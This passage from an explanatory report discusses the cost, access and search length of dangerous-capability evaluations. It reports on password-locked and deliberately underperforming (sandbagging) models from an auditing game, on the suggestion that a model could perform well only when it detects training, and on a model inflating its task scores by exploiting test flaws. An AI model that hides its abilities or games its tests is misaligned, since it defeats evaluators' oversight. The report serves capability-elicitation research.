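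Free access often costs the developer less than the value it assigns to that access. When demand is low, such as late at night, a search may use processors that would otherwise be idle. During a shortage, the developer may have to turn away paying customers to run the search. For the evaluation in the table, the developer might lose as little as $67,800 in processor time or as much as $819,000 in sales. Charnock and colleagues also count the employees who oversee a longer evaluation as a cost.

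A developer could reduce its losses by running searches at quiet times, but the evaluator would then wait longer, especially for a search with 1,000 requests that must run one after another. The two sides could avoid some disputes by agreeing before testing on a budget, in H100-hours or tokens, that the developer cannot reduce after seeing early results. The evaluator would then have no reason to please the developer during the test, though it would still have one before the next contract.

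### When the public pays

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service that runs NNsight experiments, is free to use. A team at Northeastern University develops it with support from a US National Science Foundation grant. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign with H200 and A40 GPUs. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them can hold the 405-billion-parameter Llama with more than 300 GB to spare.

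NDIF justifies the public funding by arguing that studying the internals of very large models takes more computing power than a single institution can practically provide, and needs different infrastructure from commercial AI services. Both points apply to optimization-based searches, which need gradients that commercial services rarely sell and which leave an evaluator's own machine idle between experiments. Sharing hardware also means that each user doesn't have to rent two or more processors just to hold the weights for requests that may take only a fraction of a second.

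Public funding also means that a researcher who uses NDIF to show that a model has a dangerous ability doesn't risk losing credits from the company that made it.

A free service still has to ration its processors. NDIF limits its publicly funded machines to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Other researchers can use the NNsight software, but they have to find their own hardware. Eligible users' access is also partly limited by waiting in a queue. They pay nothing however poorly they design their searches, and a handful of long searches could delay hundreds of short experiments. Giving each project a modest allowance of processor time, with more available on application, would limit these delays without charging anyone.

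NDIF also hosts only open models. Most of the dangerous-capability tests that evaluators worry about involve closed models before release, and funding for processors does not get companies to share their weights. Evaluators could still use the service to develop and debug a search at public expense before they use scarce time on a closed model.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute come closer to filling this gap, because some companies let them test models before release. A government can pay for staff and computation, so its institute does not depend on company fees. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised the British institute for recruiting leading experts with salaries that are unusually high for government. They urged the European Commission to increase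 funding and staffing at its own AI Office, and supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

Processor time is likely to be a small part of what such institutes need. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Running the evaluation in the table on one model from each of 15 companies would cost about $12 million at $4 per million tokens, or $1 million on rented H100s if every model were the size of the example.

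Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to test products that earn private companies billions of dollars. A government may also be unhappy with results that delay a release if it wants its national AI industry to lead or buys models for its armed forces. It can cut an institute's budget as easily as a company can withdraw credits.

As a compromise, companies could pay into a common fund while a separate body chooses the evaluators and sets their budgets. Each company would then pay for testing without deciding who gets the money. The Code of Practice has no such fund, though its signatories recognize the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. If the body set budgets based only on the number of tests, it would underfund evaluators who run long searches.

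## How a smaller search changes the measured ability

Delay and cost matter to an evaluation only if a search that ends early finds less than a full one. The argument that they do matter has four parts:

1. The model has an ability that plain prompting does not bring out.
2. Optimization brings out more of this ability as the number of steps grows.
3. Remote access leaves the evaluator with fewer steps.
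4. Remote evaluators therefore underestimate the model.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold for the same model, skill and interface. Each premise holds only in some cases. A few dozen fine-tuning steps can sometimes replace the long search.

### Ability that plain prompting misses

The clearest examples are models that researchers have trained to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team had to identify those two. Both underperforming models had 70 billion parameters, like the model in the example search. One of them, Cedar, imitated a model with 8 billion parameters unless the prompt began with a password. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden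 piece of text, Cedar scored 31% without the password and 58% with it.

The blue team tried 16 extra instructions on each model, including a psalm and warnings about low scores. Cedar gained less from them than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model did. Sixteen handwritten prompts are a very small search, so we can't infer from this result whether 256,000 candidates would have done better.

It is harder to say how often models fail to show this much of their ability when nobody has trained them to hide it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) explain that they built artificial cases because researchers know of only a few natural ones. The automatic prompts described earlier raised scores on a test of facts by several percentage points, which is a real gap but much smaller than Cedar's. The premise is therefore safest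 for models that may be underperforming deliberately, and weaker for models that are merely sensitive to wording.

### What extra steps add

A larger token budget can raise a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. The harness, meaning the tools, memory and control program around the model, also affected performance. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own long exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available.

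These results concern test-time compute, which lets a model work longer on a task without changing its weights. A gradient-guided search uses its budget to change the prompt, and its gains could level off much sooner or much later. Delay affects both methods. An agent must see the result of each action before choosing the next, so if the tools run on the evaluator's machine, a task with 1,000 actions needs as many dependent requests as the example search.

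Greenblatt and colleagues measured how scores changed over repeated rounds of optimization on password-locked models, which hide an ability in the same way as Cedar. They used expert iteration, in which the model attempted 640 problems per round and the program trained it on the 64 best answers. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain mistakes in code. It did worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, training had almost nothing to reinforce, so a flat score can mean that the search found too few good answers to train on.

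Extra training steps can also make a model worse. Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded code based on another model's rating instead of whether it produced the right output. The model learned a little faster at first, but its code eventually got worse because the best-rated answers were not always correct. In the auditing game, the blue team trained models on about 4,000 examples of complying with requests they might otherwise refuse, which is about 1,000 steps in batches of four. The training brought out no hidden ability in either underperforming model, and most of their scores fell.

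A longer search can also look better than it is, because it keeps the best of more noisy scores. Suppose every candidate prompt really solves 10% of timetabling puzzles, and a step of the example search tests 512 candidates on the same number of puzzles as before, 20 each. The chance that a given candidate gets at least seven right is

P(X ≥ 7) ≈ 0.0024

if its answers are independent. If the candidates' scores are also independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 512 reaches seven. That candidate appears to solve 35% of puzzles and would solve about 10% of new ones. The evaluator can correct for this by testing the winner on puzzles that the search did not use.

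Sweeps have the same problem. After the game, Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the models' weights at many strengths and divided the best score by the score without noise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. Since each ratio uses the best of many results, some of the gain on both kinds of task could be luck. They found that the method was unreliable and that it took a lot of compute on long tasks because it needs so many runs.

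The premise that more steps find more ability is reasonable for a search that has some early success to build on, optimizes the right score and tests its best results on new tasks. These results don't show how much measured ability the example search would lose by stopping at step 250 instead of step 500.

### How many steps a remote evaluator loses

At one minute per request, five days of access allow the whole example search but only 24% of the soft-prompt run's 30,000 steps. An evaluator who runs short of time can also cut the number of restarts, skills or puzzles per candidate, but each cut causes a different error. A bad starting prompt is more likely to determine the result when there are fewer restarts, and the search is more likely to pick a candidate that scored well by luck when there are fewer puzzles. Charnock and colleagues say that rate limits on public interfaces may prevent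 evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

A slow server can lower a score even without an optimization search. Yew, one of the harmless models in the auditing game, was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing except slow it down. It ran about three times slower than a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of its noughts and crosses games hit the time limit, and its results differed significantly between machines with different computing resources. Taylor and colleagues left that test out of Yew's required assessment. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by limiting tokens or turns instead of seconds.

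The loss of restarts is easy to express as a probability. Let π be the evaluator's initial estimate that the model has the ability, f the chance that one search finds it if it is there, and n the number of independent searches. If all n searches fail, and a search never finds an ability that isn't there, the estimate becomes

π(1 − f)ⁿ / [π(1 − f)ⁿ + 1 − π]

The next table starts from an estimate of 50%. The values of f are illustrative.

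| Chance that one search finds the ability | Estimate after one failed search | Estimate after five failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 7% |
| 20% | 44% | 25% |
| 10% | 47% | 37% |

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a skill, and let f be the chance that one search elicits the skill if the model has it. If cutting the search short lowers f from 40% to 10%, then after five failed searches the probability that the model has the skill is 37% instead of 7%. A single failure at f = 10% only lowers it to 47%, which is hardly worth reporting as evidence. These figures assume that the searches fail independently. They overstate the evidence from repeated failures if the searches share a weakness, for instance if no prompt of the chosen length can elicit the skill.

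An evaluator can estimate f by running the same search on a model with a known hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues have published the models from their game, and Cedar is the right size for the example search. At $8.50 of rented processor time per search, ten trial runs with one puzzle per candidate would cost $85. If three of them brought out Cedar's hidden ability, 30% would be a rough estimate of f. The real model might be easier or harder to search than Cedar, but if a search never succeeds on Cedar, its failure on another model is little evidence that the model has no hidden ability.

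### Fine-tuning in a few dozen steps

In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team was allowed to train the models. For each test it had time to cover, the team took a question the model usually got wrong and one correct answer to it written by Claude Opus 4. It trained the model on this answer 64 times, one example at a time, for about 64 steps. It saved several versions during training and kept the one that did best on the test.

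This brought out all of Cedar's hidden ability on those tests. Its score rose from 75% to 92% on a set of reasoning problems and from 37% to 54% on difficult science questions. With the password, it scored 90% and 45% respectively. The blue team concluded from these gains that Cedar had been underperforming, though it had believed the opposite after trying 16 prompts and reading many transcripts.

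The researchers trained the models on capture-the-flag exercises only after the game. Training on one example raised Cedar's score from 31% to 59%, just above its score with the password. It also raised the score of Oak, the other underperforming model, from 28% to 64%. Oak had done badly only on these exercises.

Greenblatt and colleagues found similar results with models of about 7 billion parameters. On mathematics and coding, a few good demonstrations recovered nearly all the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

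Training on a few examples can still take many steps. When Greenblatt and colleagues had fewer than 256 demonstrations, they repeated them until the model had processed between 256 and 1,024 examples. That would take 32 to 128 steps in batches of eight, or 256 to 1,024 steps one at a time, which could equal the number of dependent requests in the example search.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) directly compared training with prompt searches. They used eight methods to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tried to recover it with five prompt-based methods, including GCG and AutoPrompt, and six methods that changed weights or activations.

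The most successful removal method lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt-based method raised the score only to 28%, while the best change to the weights or activations raised it to 66%. Even with a fast connection, an evaluator who could only search over prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

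Che and colleagues' fine-tuning runs all used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight removal methods, a single step on a batch of 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. They also report that changing the weights or activations took fewer forward and backward passes than the best prompt searches did.

The table shows the waiting time for each kind of training if every step is a separate request that waits one minute. Expert iteration has two requests per round, one for the attempts and one for the training.

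| Method | Model size | Material | Steps in sequence | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by Taylor and colleagues | 70 billion | 1 demonstration | about 64 | about 1 hour |
| Fine-tuning by Che and colleagues | 8 billion | up to 128 examples | up to 16 | up to 16 minutes |
| Fine-tuning by Greenblatt and colleagues | about 7 billion | 1 to 255 demonstrations | up to 1,024 | up to 17 hours |
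| Expert iteration by Greenblatt and colleagues | about 7 billion | 32,000 scored attempts | 50 rounds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Example search | 70 billion | 256,000 candidate prompts | 1,000 requests | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The waiting nearly disappears if the host trains the model in one job and returns the saved versions for testing. Training a 70-billion-parameter model 64 times on a 1,000-token demonstration takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than 1% of those in the example search, though testing the saved versions may take more.

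When a few dozen training steps can bring out a skill, the speed of the interface hardly matters, and permission to fine-tune matters much more. A developer might also find standard fine-tuning easier to allow, because it exposes less of the model than the gradients a prompt search needs.

### Limits of the fine-tuning evidence

One limitation of this evidence is that researchers had deliberately hidden or suppressed abilities they knew the models had. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to unlock, because training had made the skill prominent before they locked it behind a password. When they trained a very small model to hide its skill from the beginning, unlocking it took two to four times as much data. This was still a small amount of data, but the experiment used a toy task and a model with 18 million parameters.

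A model that underperforms because of its own goals might resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such a model could perform well whenever it detects training and underperform otherwise. If training depends on rewards, the model could also fail so consistently that there are no successes to reinforce. The auditing game did not test either possibility.

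The evaluators also had good demonstrations, which in the auditing game came from a stronger model. That source is unavailable when the model being tested is the strongest in the world. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left scores well below the hidden ability, no matter how many they used. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to write a good demonstration at all. Taylor and colleagues add that another model's demonstrations could disrupt how a reasoning model thinks through a problem.

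Demonstrations may also have to match the skill closely. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, but training the model Oak on reasoning or ordinary coding did not improve its capture-the-flag score. An evaluator testing 30 skills should therefore plan for 30 sets of demonstrations.

Training can also cause the opposite problem by teaching a model something new. Oak reached 64% after training, compared with 41% with its password and 56% for the red team's starting model. Some of that gain probably came from the demonstration itself. The effect was extreme in noughts and crosses because the opponent always responded in the same way. A harmless model went from 28% to 98%, possibly just by copying the winning moves.

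Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, or someone might steal the weights, the score after training is the one that matters. If the model will be available only through prompts, that score is still useful as a cautious estimate. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt-based methods on 64 of 65 models. It matched or beat a method that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives the safer estimate, but it underestimated the ability of at least five models.

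An evaluator who has good demonstrations of a skill with clear right answers should ask for permission to fine-tune before asking for a faster interface. Long prompt searches are still worth running when nobody can write the demonstrations, the developer won't allow training, or the evaluator needs to know what prompts alone can bring out. In those cases, slow responses can still limit the search enough that it misses an ability.

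### Reporting a search that stopped early

In the auditing game, a search that stopped early led to a wrong conclusion. Before any training, prompting raised Oak's score on capture-the-flag exercises by eight percentage points, and the blue team estimated a 75% chance that Oak was underperforming on them. In the second phase, the team had 80 person-hours and ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools. It tried versions of Oak trained on other tasks, saw no improvement and lowered its estimate to 45%. A later experiment showed that training on tasks that involve tools would have raised Oak's score by 36 points. The limit was staff time, but a slow queue could lead to the same mistake.

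Reports can show when a small search may have understated a model's ability. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe the system they tested, their methods and their budget, including tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. It also recommends calling a score a lower bound if it was still improving when the budget ran out. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders describe the models it sells, but this advice makes it harder for any developer to present a weak search as proof of safety.

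For an optimization search, a reader also needs details that OpenAI's list does not state explicitly. The next table shows what a report on an unfinished timetabling search might contain.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | 180 of 500 | Most of the planned search did not run |
| Candidates per step | 512, each tested on 20 puzzles | With so few puzzles, some winners will be lucky |
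| Restarts | 2 of 5 | A poor starting prompt could explain the failure |
| Stopping reason | Access ended | The evaluator did not choose to stop |
| Trend on new puzzles | Rose from 4% at step 60 to 11% at step 180 | More steps might have found more |
| Trial on a model with a hidden skill | Found it in 3 of 10 runs | A search of this size often misses an ability |

The trend should be measured on puzzles not used in the search. The best score within the search can only stay level or rise, so it will look like progress even when the prompt is no better on new puzzles. The number of new puzzles determines how small a gain can be distinguished from chance. With 200 new puzzles, a rise from 4% to 11% is unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 10% to 12% easily could be.

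When the score trend is flat, the evaluator should report the score and why the search stopped. If the score rose to 60% and stayed there through five restarts, the search has probably found most of what it can. If it stayed at zero, the search may never have found an initial success to build on, and the evaluator should report that possibility.

High scores also need checking, because a long search has more chances to find a shortcut. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. An evaluator who finds a prompt that solves 80% of timetabling puzzles should read some of the timetables before reporting that score.
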